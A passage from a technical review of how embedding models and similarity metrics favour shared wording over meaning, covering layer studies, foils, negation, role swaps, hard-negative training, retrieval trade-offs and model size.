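Probe accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. The probes were therefore least accurate at recovering words from the layers where foils most often beat paraphrases, which contradicts the simple explanation. However, each probe fits a matrix with millions of entries, typically to no more than 3,000 passages of 50 tokens, so low accuracy may partly reflect too little training data.

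The middle layers did not make up for this by representing meaning better. When the team ran MTEB tasks on each layer, scores for classification, search and STS improved at first, dropped in the middle and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few but not always the last, so developers who use the final layer by default may lose some accuracy. Scores for re-ordering search results barely changed with depth, and clustering scores mostly rose.

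Earlier work by Skean and colleagues linked the strongest vectors to layers where a text's token vectors are most compressed, meaning they lie along few directions. Rizwan and colleagues also measured compression, but found that vectors were weak at the most compressed point and improved only as the token vectors spread out again. Compression cannot be the whole cause of this dip, because KaLM, which lets every token attend in both directions, showed a similar one although its compression stayed about constant.

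### What the bias does to automatic grading

Some software that grades summaries also uses these internal vectors. BERTScore matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, using the cosine of their vectors at one layer of a language model. It averages these similarities in each direction and combines the two averages. BARTScore instead measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other.

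Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles with human-written summaries. For each article, a language model wrote a distractor of similar length to the summary that reused the article's words but was about something else. The distractor scored at least as high as the real summary in 64 percent of cases with BERTScore and 20 percent with BARTScore. The average BERTScore was 0.691 for distractors and 0.649 for summaries.

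The 64 percent comes from an unusually hostile test. The real summaries must have been compared with the article, because they averaged 0.649 and a summary compared with itself would score 1. The distractors were written to use as many of the article's words as possible. BERTScore more commonly compares a new summary with a human-written one, which would share fewer words with such a distractor. Nobody is likely to submit these distractors as summaries, but a poor summary that copies phrases from the article could get an inflated score from the same weakness.

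Shared wording also affected attempts to correct single facts stored in a model's weights. After 2,000 such edits to Llama 3, the model's most likely next word had changed for 56.6 percent of unrelated prompts worded like an edited fact, and for 49.3 percent of those worded differently. Most of the damage therefore did not depend on shared wording.

### Sentences that share only their form

Foils usually share both words and sentence form with their source, so the layer study cannot show how much form contributes. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated form from shared words. They collected 2,098 sentences of six to ten words that fall into 96 part-of-speech patterns, such as article, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, article, noun. Language models wrote a twin for each sentence, with the same pattern but an unrelated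 meaning. The twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Sentences and their twins had an average word overlap of only 0.1.

To estimate what a pattern contributes to a vector, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of other sentences with that pattern. Their meanings differ and roughly cancel out, so the average, **S**, mostly reflects the shared form. They then removed this direction from the sentence's vector **x**:

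**x** − ((**x** · **S**) / ‖**S**‖²) **S**

The result is at right angles to **S**. They estimated a direction for meaning the same way, by averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages, which share its meaning but not its words.

The models were DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and the much smaller Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. In DeepSeek-V3, similarity of form was high from the first layers and stayed roughly level. Similarity of meaning, measured between sentences and their paraphrases, started low, peaked in the central layers and dropped at the last layer. In checkpoints of a fourth model, Pythia, form accounted for as much as half of the vectors' squared length very early in training, while meaning built up later.

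The peak for meaning in the central layers seems to conflict with the weak middle layers that Rizwan and colleagues found. The choice of models explains part of the difference. Acevedo and colleagues also found an early peak followed by a dip in Gemma 3, but not in DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2, and three of the six models in the layer study are Gemma 3 or derive from it. The tests also differ, because Acevedo and colleagues did not test their paraphrases against foils.

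#### Does form itself pull vectors together?

These similarity figures compare the neighbourhoods of a sentence and its twin, not the cosine between them. If the traveler sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals is X, the measure uses the rank of X's twin among the fox sentence's neighbours. With N sentences and an average rank r, the similarity is 1 − 2r/N, so unrelated sets score 0.

In DeepSeek-V3, similarity of form exceeded 0.7 at every layer when the last six token vectors were joined end to end, and 0.4 when they were averaged. A value of 0.4 corresponds to an average rank of about 630 out of 2,098, where chance would give about 1,050. So even after averaging, form influences which sentences lie near each other, but it is far from determining them.

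Length may account for some of this, because sentences with the same pattern have the same number of words. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same comments to different lengths and found that their average similarity with BGE rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150, but hardly changed with mpnet. The effect is probably smaller among sentences of six to ten words.

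A second experiment does use cosines. For each sentence, Acevedo and colleagues ranked all the paraphrases by cosine, then calculated the percentage of sentences for which the right one was in the top three. The paraphrases differed in form from their sources by design. The table gives this percentage at each model's best layer.

| Removed from the sentence vector | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
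|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 91 | 55 |
| Its own form | 90 | 92 | 64 |
| Another pattern's form | 85 | 90 | 54 |
| Its meaning | 66 | 66 | 42 |

Removing the form direction made the right paraphrase easier to find, clearly in two of the three models, while removing another pattern's form did not help. This is good evidence that form distorts cosine similarity somewhat, but none of these models was trained for similarity, so it is still unclear how much form matters in encoders that were. On the neighbourhood measure, removing form made paraphrases less similar, possibly because it also removed information about how each noun relates to the verb.

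#### Form against roles

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the effects of form and roles. The researchers wrote 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and four variants of each, then compared each variant with its original in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The variants ranked in the same order in all four models.

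| Rank by cosine | Variant | Who saves whom | Form | Main words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same | same |
| 2 | The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive | same |
| 3 | The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | synonyms |
| 4 | The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | passive | synonyms |

People ranked the variants differently. The 117 volunteers whose ratings counted gave similarly high scores to the two variants that kept the original roles and similarly low scores to the two that reversed them.

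The models' ranking gives clearer evidence about the effect of shared words than about the effect of form. The passive sentence scored higher than the synonym sentence, although only the synonym sentence keeps the original's form, so shared words outweighed shared form. The role swap could have scored higher than the passive because of its form, but the passive also adds "was" and "by", which lowers its lexical overlap to 0.67.

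Another experiment kept the main words constant. It used 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". In all four models, similarity fell as the number of grammatical differences grew, whether or not the same person was giving. Sharing the same roles had no consistent effect. When two sentences differed in one grammatical feature, three of the models placed those with the same roles closer together, but this advantage vanished or reversed with more differences. People rated sentences with the same roles as more similar in every case tested.

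### Information that cosine leaves unused

A model might fail these tests because it never encodes who did what, or because it does but this information barely affects the score. Denning and colleagues found signs of both. They trained classifiers to tell from pairs of sentence vectors whether the roles matched, and accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another classifier used only the weights between the main words from one of BERT's attention heads (the components that set how much each token draws on the others). It was right 79 percent of the time, even on constructions absent from its training data. So BERT does encode the roles, but only weakly in the vector for the whole sentence.

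The most striking evidence that trained encoders retain word order comes from attempts to reconstruct texts from their embeddings. In the attack that Morris and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), one network predicts the text from its embedding, and another repeatedly corrects the prediction by comparing its embedding with the target. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports that the best version recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly. The networks can also predict a likely word order from patterns learned from English, so exact recovery is weaker evidence where one order is far more plausible than another.

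An embedding can contain enough information to recover word order and still rank a foil above a paraphrase. The earlier calculation split an embedding into a part of length 1 for words and a part of length r for roles. If r is 0.1, the foil's cosine with the source is 1/1.01, or 0.99. If the paraphrase's word part has a cosine of 0.87 with the source's, its total cosine is 0.88/1.01, or 0.87. The foil ranks much higher, yet a classifier that looks only at the role part could identify every role swap. The role part would have to be about 3.6 times as long for the paraphrase to rank higher.

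Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, give a different kind of evidence that cosine misses shared information. They made several vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of the start marker. In the language models Electra and DeBERTa, the cosine between these two was near 0, yet simple classifiers did about equally well with either on most of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together, but classifiers performed very differently with each.

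Nastase and Merlo also trained a network to recognise sentences with the same sequence of phrases. For BERT and Electra, a network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the other, so both kinds must encode the phrases in much the same way. For DeBERTa, the network failed on every kind. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine does not reflect. Their evidence bears only indirectly on structural bias, because they compared different vectors of the same sentence rather than vectors of different sentences, and did not test encoders trained for similarity.

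The clearest demonstration comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used captions like "orange square and blue triangle". Linear classifiers trained on the text embeddings alone identified the right attribute for each object in 99 to 100 percent of cases. But when CLIP used cosine similarity to choose between a picture's true caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was right only 50 to 58 percent of the time. Applying one linear transformation to the text embeddings, trained on swapped captions, raised this to between 94 and 97 percent without changing CLIP itself. These tests compared images with texts, so the size of the gain may differ for comparisons between two texts.

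For text-only encoders, *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* proposes a similar repair for negation. It gives more weight to the dimensions that change most when a sentence is negated and leaves the encoder unchanged. The new weights apply only to tasks that involve negation, because other tasks may need the original balance. Such repairs have limits, since the linear probe on measurements recovered little about quantities.

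#### Decodable does not mean used

A classifier can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not need. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to identify which attributes a caption mentions, without linking them to objects. A classifier on these text embeddings still matched attributes to objects correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent by chance.

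*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a stricter test that removes a property from the vectors and measures how much the model's performance on its main task changes. The removal has to be precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the 2020 paper's method, while two newer methods passed this check. Acevedo and colleagues applied the same logic when they removed form and tested the effect on paraphrase search. The corresponding test for roles would remove role information from a trained encoder's embeddings and compare the cosines of foils and paraphrases before and after. If the cosines hardly changed, the encoder's score depended little on roles, even if a classifier could easily read them from the embeddings.

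## How training data changes the bias

How much an encoder's similarity score changes when meaning changes depends heavily on the text pairs it was trained on. Nikolaev and Padó attributed the weight that encoders give to nouns to training data, but they did not vary that data. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues came closer to doing so by using HEROS, a set of sentence pairs that differ by about one word, to compare 60 encoders with different training.

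### HEROS: one changed word

To build HEROS, Chiang and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit comments of 9 to 24 words. They picked one important verb or adjective in each and made six altered versions of each comment, which gives six sets of 1,000 pairs. For the comment "And that is why it is (or was) illegal", the changes were as follows.

| Set | Change |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "illegal" becomes "illegitimate" |
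| Antonym | "illegal" becomes "legal" |
| Random word | "illegal" becomes "here" |
| Typo | "illegal" becomes "illiegal" |
| Negated main verb | "that is why" becomes "that is not why" |
| Negated adjective or verb | "illegal" becomes "not illegal" |

The team chose the synonyms and antonyms by hand, which took 72 hours, and used BERT to suggest the random words. They did not assign correct similarity scores to the pairs, because the right score depends on the use. Instead, they rescaled each encoder's average scores so that unrelated sentences score 0 and identical ones 1, then compared them across the sets. Word overlap is very high in all six sets, so it cannot explain a large difference between, say, synonyms and negations.

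The results depended mainly on the training data.

| Training data | Typical matching pairs | Score of negated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs only | a question and its answer | high |
| Paraphrase mixture, including inference data | a sentence and one that follows from it, or two duplicate questions | low |
| 1.17 billion pairs from 32 datasets | Reddit conversations, citations, questions and answers | high, and for most encoders above synonym changes |
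| Unlabelled sentences | often a sentence and itself | high, and sometimes above synonym changes |
| Unlabelled sentences, then inference data | a sentence and one that follows from it | much lower than before |

With an encoder from the third row, a search for "that is why it is illegal" would probably rank "that is not why it is illegal" above a version of the query that only replaces "illegal" with a synonym. Averaged GloVe vectors do the same, because "not" adds very little to the average.

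The choice of network does not explain the differences. MiniLM-L6 and mpnet-base both appear in each of the first three groups. GTR and Sentence-T5 are both built on Google's T5 and trained on questions and answers, but Sentence-T5 was also trained on inference data, and only it reacts strongly to negation. This may also be why sentence-t5-large came first among the 29 encoders in Sentence Smith, where negations and antonyms made up about two thirds of the foils.

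#### Why the pairs matter

In contrastive training, the choice of matching pairs defines what "similar" means. If questions are paired with their answers, "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open" both match the question "Is the bridge open?", so training on such pairs does little to separate them. The texts that training pushes away are mostly answers to other questions, which differ in topic.

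For each sentence in an inference dataset, annotators wrote one that must be true if the original is, one that might be true and one that must be false. Developers use the true one as the match and the false one as a hard negative. The false sentence usually concerns the same people and things, so the encoder has to detect the contradiction.

The 1.17-billion-pair mixture also includes inference data, but Chiang and colleagues put its share at 0.24 percent, which they think is too little to have much effect.

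Badly matched training pairs can also teach an encoder the wrong kind of similarity. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, reports removing a set of scientific abstracts from the training mixture because it paired sentences that play the same role in an abstract. Such pairs would have taught the encoder to group sentences by function instead of meaning.

The comparison between groups is not a controlled experiment, because the paraphrase mixture contains 11 datasets and inference data is only one source. The last two rows of the table are better evidence because they compare the same encoders before and after training on inference data. This training lowered the scores of negations and antonyms and raised those of synonyms. For most encoders, it also raised the scores of typos.

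These differences do not appear in STS results. One encoder trained on the large mixture and one trained on paraphrases averaged 81.07 and 81.12, respectively, on the standard STS sets, yet only the first gave negated sentences very high similarity scores. None of the six HEROS edits swaps who does what, so an encoder can react correctly to all of them and still miss a role swap.

### Hard negatives from inference data

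Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, popularised the use of contradictions as hard negatives. They trained BERT on about 314,000 sentences, each paired with one that follows from it, and got a rank correlation of 84.9 on the development set of the STS Benchmark. Adding a contradiction to each pair as a hard negative raised the score to 86.2. Training the model to match sentences with their contradictions instead gave about 77.5.

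The matching pairs mattered more for this score than the hard negatives. With 134,000 pairs from each source and no hard negatives, an encoder trained on inference data scored 84.1, compared with 81.8 for duplicate questions from Quora, 81.5 for captions of the same picture and 79.7 for back-translated paraphrases. Gao and colleagues point out that the inference pairs share fewer words, with an overlap of 39 percent, against 60 percent for the Quora questions and 55 percent for the back-translations. Counting words helps an encoder less when it must match sentences that share few of them, though the four sources also differ in quality and style.

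*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) isolates the effect of the negatives. The paper estimates a language model's uncertainty from the cosine similarity between its answers, so the encoder has to distinguish similar answers that disagree. Its hard negatives are wrong answers to the same question. The untrained encoders had an average AUC of 0.679 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. Training with matching pairs alone lowered it to 0.650, negatives from other questions raised it to 0.705, and hard negatives raised it to 0.759. Negatives from other questions help less because the encoder can often separate them by topic alone.

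Training on inference data does not help an encoder detect changes in word order. The SimCSE encoder that Peng and colleagues tested had trained on inference data, yet it accepted nearly every pair in the Wikipedia part of PAWS as paraphrases. Contradictions in inference data often contain a negation, an antonym or a different activity but seldom the same words in another order, so the encoder learned to detect only the kinds of difference it had seen.

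SimCSE trained only on short sentences and never on queries paired with documents, so its weak search results on MTEB may not be due to the hard negatives.

### Matching phrases instead of training

Peng and colleagues avoided the problem of unseen edits by leaving the encoder unchanged. Their method compares short grammatical spans of the two sentences and uses an assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

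Part of the gain comes from comparing smaller pieces. On the Wikipedia part of PAWS, BERT's accuracy was 56.8 percent with whole-sentence embeddings, 62.4 percent with single-token matching, and 62.6 percent with grammatical spans. Spans of randomly chosen words reached only 57.2 percent. Grammar helped SimCSE more, with accuracy of 66.0 percent for grammatical spans and 63.3 percent for single tokens.

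The token vectors still carry information from the rest of the sentence, which can hide a difference between matched spans. In "Harris announced on twitter that he will quit" and the same sentence with "James" in place of "Harris", the spans "Harris announced" and "James announced" get similar vectors because their contexts are identical. Peng and colleagues therefore kept the matching but embedded each matched span again on its own. This raised the share of Wikipedia non-paraphrases that Sentence-BERT recognised from 29.5 to 64.4 percent, but SimCSE improved only from 52.3 to 54.1 percent.

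On ordinary paraphrase data, SimCSE's accuracy fell slightly with alignment, from 74.6 to 73.7 percent on news sentences and from 87.7 to 87.3 percent on tweets, while BERT and Sentence-BERT improved slightly on both. The larger drawback is that the method needs a parser, several vectors per sentence and a separate matching step for every pair, so it suits re-ordering a short list better than searching millions of documents.

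### Retraining on near-copies

Jina AI retrained two encoders, its own jina-embeddings-v2 and BGE-base, on about 11,000 examples of negation and changed word order. In one training triplet, the source is "The river flows from the mountains to the sea", the match describes the same flow in other words, and the negative has the river flowing from the sea to the mountains. Training took five minutes. The table shows the cosine similarity of five hand-checked pairs before and after.

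| Pair | Jina before | Jina after | BGE before | BGE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flew from Paris to Tokyo / drove from Tokyo to Paris | 0.944 | 0.865 | 0.932 | 0.867 |
| Dinner before the movie / movie before dinner | 0.983 | 0.926 | 0.968 | 0.933 |
| Rising temperature melted snow / melting snow cooled temperature | 0.900 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.837 |
| Coffee better than tea / tea better than coffee | 0.946 | 0.876 | 0.972 | 0.903 |
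| Standing by the table / standing far from the table | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.833 | 0.433 |

The last row shows by far the largest drop. Jina AI counts it as negation, although neither sentence contains "not". About 10,000 of the 11,000 training examples concerned negation, and the drops are correspondingly larger for negation than for the other categories. A little of the training's effect also carried over to scrambled text, as randomly shuffled sentences moved further from their originals by 0.04 to 0.11 for Jina's encoder and 0.02 to 0.04 for BGE.

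These figures cover only the cosines of near-copies. Retraining may have lowered the cosines of paraphrases too, so it is unclear from these figures whether the retrained encoders rank paraphrases above foils. Jina AI published no STS or search scores for these encoders.

Other work confirms that training on one kind of pair transfers poorly to other kinds. On STS3k, SentBERT handled swaps well only when its training data included them.

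### Generated foils as hard negatives

Developers now generate foils because human annotators are too slow to write them for millions of sentences. SNCSE, an early method by Wang and colleagues, used rules to negate each training sentence. It treated the result as a "soft" negative, which should score below an exact copy but above an unrelated text. On HEROS, only some SNCSE encoders scored negated sentences lower than other encoders did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the rules mishandled contractions such as "don't", which would have weakened the encoders even on negation, the one edit they were trained for.

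Language models can write more varied foils. *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) replaced the human-written matches and contradictions of inference data with generated ones. For the multilingual encoder in *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrote up to five near-copies of each sentence. Some of the ten published examples keep nearly the same meaning as the original. One foil for "Tonight will be long" is "Tonight will not be short", and another turns "You got the archaeologist and the psychologist wrong" into a statement that you did not get them right. Training on such foils teaches the encoder to separate paraphrases.

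Search training has a similar problem. Developers usually find hard negatives by taking highly ranked documents that the dataset does not mark as relevant. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) warns that many of these are relevant, because most datasets mark only a few correct documents per query. It adds that a model trained only on hard negatives may fail to learn good general representations.

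#### What the foils teach

*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* tests rule-made foils by comparing two encoders that use the same pooling, only one of which was trained with foils. Both started from all-mpnet-base-v2 and were trained on 3.3 million pairs, each matching a term with a synonym or with its dictionary definition. The foils were definitions altered by five rules, including negation.

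When trained without the altered definitions, the encoder distinguished correct definitions from negated ones with an AUC of 0.528, barely better than chance. Training with them raised the AUC to 0.984. But the share of terms with the right definition in the top ten search results hardly changed (65.7 percent without them, 65.1 percent with them). Dictionaries rarely contain negated definitions, so learning to reject them did not improve the search.

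The test alters definitions in the same ways as the training data, although for terms the encoder had not seen. The near-perfect AUC therefore shows that an encoder can learn to detect these kinds of edit, but it does not show that the encoder can detect changes in meaning generally.

Training made the encoder worse at finding paraphrases of noun phrases, such as "a car that is red" for "red car". The original encoder ranked the right paraphrase in the top ten 70.4 percent of the time. This fell to 65.5 percent after training without altered definitions and to 62.3 percent after training with them. Accuracy fell most for phrases whose meaning depends on an unstated relation, such as "electric car" for a car powered by electricity. Most of the loss came from using dictionary pairs as matches, since they do not teach that relation, and a smaller part came from the altered definitions.

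#### The cost in search

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found a much larger drop in retrieval performance. They trained four encoders on 100,000 search questions paired with relevant passages. They then repeated the training with about 24,000 added foils that negate a sentence, exchange roles or properties, or reverse a spatial relation. The table gives the results on NanoBEIR, a collection of small search tests that the encoders had not trained on. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

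| Encoder | Search training | With foils added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

In return, the encoders gave clearly lower scores to negated and spatially reversed sentences. They improved less on role and property swaps, the most important of the three edits for structural bias, even with thousands of examples. Scores for these swaps still overlapped with those of other kinds of pair.

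Ralev and colleagues explain the trade-off with a theoretical argument about encoders that score by cosine. If a text must stay close to every topic it mentions, its embedding has to be roughly the sum of those topics' embeddings, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get nearly the same embedding.

The argument adapts a proof about image-and-text models, and the version for text is informal. It must also be incomplete, because the encoders that Deng retrained on PAWS could distinguish many sentences with swapped words while using a single vector per sentence, though they did worse on other tasks.

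The size of the drop probably depends on the training setup, so the 40 percent drop for the strongest encoder may reflect this setup more than a general limit. Ralev and colleagues used each foil's source sentence as its own match, so these triplets contained no paraphrases. An encoder can satisfy them by lowering the cosine for any small change of wording, including harmless ones, which would hurt search. Training runs were also short, typically about four minutes.

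Mixing the data differently can avoid most of the loss. *Negative Matters* (2025) trained one encoder on public search data, on synthetic data with generated hard negatives, and on both. On HotpotQA, a search test whose questions need several documents, the encoder scored 77.6 with search data, 57.9 with synthetic data and 75.9 with both. On MS MARCO, another search test, the scores in the same order were 43.4, 29.3 and 42.4. The synthetic data helped with clustering, where the scores for biology abstracts were 37.7, 43.8 and 42.7.

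For models that match images with captions, *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also found that earlier methods of teaching word combinations lowered search accuracy below that of plain CLIP. Its own method, which uses no hard negatives, avoided this drop.

### Do search and paraphrase detection need different scores?

These results may mean that no encoder can serve both search and paraphrase detection well, because the two uses require different texts to be grouped together. Developers' choices of hard negatives show this difference. *DIVER* (2025), a search system, has a language model write negatives that repeat a few words of the query but concern another subject. For "How to grow roses", a suitable negative discusses rose-colored lipstick or the Wars of the Roses. A text explaining how *not* to grow roses would be a good negative for paraphrase detection but perhaps not for search,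 because a gardener might want to read it.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, an earlier version of *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how general-purpose encoders handle negation. Cao negated the first sentence of each STS Benchmark training pair and checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to its partner. When human raters had scored the pair's similarity between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the negation was closer in 51.6 percent of cases. Even above 0.8, the partner was closer only 77.3 percent of the time. The encoders in effect treated a negated sentence as roughly equivalent to the original, which is tolerable for finding texts on a topic but wrong for checking facts. Cao warns that retraining on negation could harm search, and so re-weights the embedding's dimensions instead.

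But topic search and paraphrase detection conflict less than this suggests. A ranking that puts the paraphrase first, the foil second and unrelated texts last would suit both. The conflict comes partly from the training loss, which treats every text as either a match or a negative. It pushes the foil "The tiger bites the snake" away from the source just as it does the unrelated "The banker signs the letter", and it pushes the foil harder if the foil starts out closer. SNCSE used soft negatives to try to place foils between matches and negatives.

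Some conflicts remain even when an encoder ranks texts perfectly by meaning. A paraphrase of a question would rank high, but it is useless to the person asking, who needs an answer, even one worded differently.

#### Instructions to the encoder

Many recent encoders let users specify which relation to look for by putting an instruction before the query, such as a request to find the answer or a translation. The documents get no instruction, so one stored index can serve several tasks.

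*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions work. Across eight encoders and about 50 instructions, irrelevant instructions often did as well as relevant ones. For one of the best encoders, a string of random letters was among the top instructions on a set of science questions. The team then added a paraphrase of each query to the candidates, which a search for answers or translations should ignore. On the science questions, the share of correct first results was at most 21.4 percent before this change and at most 6.2 percent after it. On translation, two encoders, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and Microsoft's harrier, stayed above 95 percent, while the others fell to between 25 and 67 percent.

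Myntti and colleagues attribute the bias to training data that rarely includes texts that resemble the query but have the wrong relation to it. They retrained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B using each query's paraphrase as the match when the instruction was to find similar text, and sometimes as a negative when the instruction was to find the answer or the translation. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right text ranked first.

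| Candidates | Answers, before | Answers, after | Translations, before | Translations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4 | 70.6 | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| Plus unrelated queries | 68.5 | 70.2 | 76.9 | 83.3 |
| Plus paraphrases of the queries | 1.4 | 47.0 | 10.2 | 56.9 |

Scores on ordinary search fell by less than two points, and scores on the broad English MTEB suite changed little. The same training without the paraphrases as negatives did not improve the last row. This is the best evidence so far that one encoder can learn two kinds of similarity with only small losses, far below those that Ralev and colleagues measured.

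However, an encoder retrained on reading-comprehension questions improved only slightly on the science questions when paraphrases were present. The experiment shows that an instruction can switch an encoder between finding paraphrases and finding answers. It did not include foils, so it did not test whether an instruction can make an encoder notice a role swap. Earlier results on that point are discouraging, because instructions barely helped Instructor on SugarCrepe++ and did not put the Qwen3 encoders ahead on ALEE.

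#### Separate models

Developers can also train different versions for different uses. Two runs from the MoganBert-TR recipe had almost the same overall score, 66.97 and 66.88, but the second was better at search and worse at STS and at classifying sentence pairs. The developers averaged the weights of several runs instead of choosing one.

Some encoders have separate versions for different tasks. Jina AI's newer models, for example, have a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for matching texts, which Michail and colleagues used when they ran ALEE. Vectors made with different weights are not directly comparable, so if documents as well as queries go through an adapter, a company that needs both topic search and duplicate detection would have to store two vectors for every document.

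#### Checking a short list

The remaining reply is to let the encoder find candidates by topic and leave the finer distinctions to a second step. Ralev and colleagues recommend this and tested how simple the second step can be. Their checkers compare the token vectors of the two texts through a table of cosines,

Mᵢⱼ = cos(**q**ᵢ, **c**ⱼ)

where **q**ᵢ is the vector of the query's token i and **c**ⱼ that of the candidate's token j. The simplest successful method for search, MaxSim, takes the best match for each query token and averages these values. It improved the order of search results more consistently than the other checkers when the encoder stayed fixed, but it gave foils almost the same score as exact copies. This is to be expected, since MaxSim, like DecAtt on PAWS, matches words without regard to their position.

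A small transformer that reads the whole table gave foils much lower scores, especially when Ralev and colleagues trained it together with the encoder. It can detect that "snake" near the start of one sentence matches "snake" at the end of the other. Checkers that did better on search tests were not necessarily better at rejecting foils. Similarly, rerankers built for relevance did no better than encoders on PAWS.

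The test of foils reports only the average score of foils, which is a weakness because crossed matches do not prove that the meaning is different. "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" also reverses the order of the two animals in the source, but it means the same thing. A checker that learned to reject every crossing would reject this paraphrase along with the foil. To learn the difference, it would need training pairs in which the order changes but the roles do not.

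## Whether larger encoders show less bias

Larger encoders score better on most general benchmarks, but their gains on tests of structural bias are less consistent. Changing the training data at a fixed size often matters more than increasing the size. Most published comparisons also vary something besides size, so they do not isolate its effect.

### Qwen3 at three sizes

Alibaba's Qwen3 encoders come close to a fair comparison of model sizes. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All three went through the same training stages, starting with about 150 million synthetic text pairs, and all use the last token's vector as the embedding. But their embeddings have 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions, the smallest network has 28 layers while the other two have 36, and each starts from a different language model.

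The table lists their leaderboard scores alongside results from ALEE, which pairs translations with edited copies, and from Opitz and Michail's measurement benchmark.

| Score | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB, multilingual average | 64.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| ALEE, triplet accuracy (percent) | 69.1 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Measurements, agreement with true distances (τ) | 38.4 | 39.5 | 37.2 |
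| Whole numbers, agreement with spelling (τ) | 50.8 | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Whole numbers, agreement with value (τ) | 25.2 | 27.3 | 25.1 |

Larger encoders clearly did better on ALEE. On measurements, however, a network 13 times as large did no better than the smaller one, and its cosine similarities followed the spelling of whole numbers about as closely. MiniLM-L6, with 22 million parameters, scored 39.0 on measurements, slightly above the largest Qwen3 model.

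The larger Qwen3 models seem to hold more information about quantities than their cosine similarities reflect. When Opitz and Michail trained a regression to weight the dimensions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out phrases rose from 33.7 to 41.5, while the smallest model's fell from 33.7 to 31.9. Longer embeddings give the regression more dimensions to weight, so the gain may come from embedding length as much as from model size.

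The flat scores could also reflect the test's format, because a large encoder can look weak when its input is unfamiliar. The test uses phrases such as "5 meters", which are much shorter than the texts most encoders train on. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-8B does poorly on single words, while all-mpnet-base-v2, with 110 million parameters, handles them well. Adding a short prompt before the word improved the models' scores by 0.04 to 0.73.

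On ALEE, accuracy improved more with model size on negation than on role swaps. Averaged over the three collections, accuracy on negation, which usually adds a word, rose from 70.6 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 84.3 percent for the largest. Accuracy on role swaps, which most directly test who did what, rose from 67.9 to 77.9 percent.

The largest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, ranked only sixth among the 17 encoders. LaBSE, which has fewer than 600 million parameters, averaged 87.9 percent, and a multilingual GTE encoder of similar size scored within 0.2 points of the Qwen3 model. Michail and colleagues conclude that parameter count is not the main factor. However, the ranking does not isolate the effect of size, because LaBSE was trained on translation pairs and ALEE's sources are translations.

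### Smaller families

ALEE and the measurement benchmark also include pairs of encoders from the same developer. The ALEE figures are triplet accuracy in percent, averaged over its three collections.

| Smaller and larger version | ALEE | Measurements (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5, base and large | 82.9, 85.4 | 35.4, 39.2 |
| Granite multilingual, 107 and 278 million | 71.4, 73.2 | 27.1, 30.4 |
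| Granite multilingual R2, 97 and 311 million | – | 26.4, 31.1 |
| Jina v5, nano and small | 72.6, 74.0 | – |
| Harrier, 270 and 600 million | – | 42.0, 40.9 |

The larger version did better in every pair except Harrier, but never by more than five points. The models in each pair differ in more than size. The larger E5 and Granite models also produce longer embeddings, and Microsoft built one Harrier model on a network from Google's Gemma 3 and the other on one from Qwen3.

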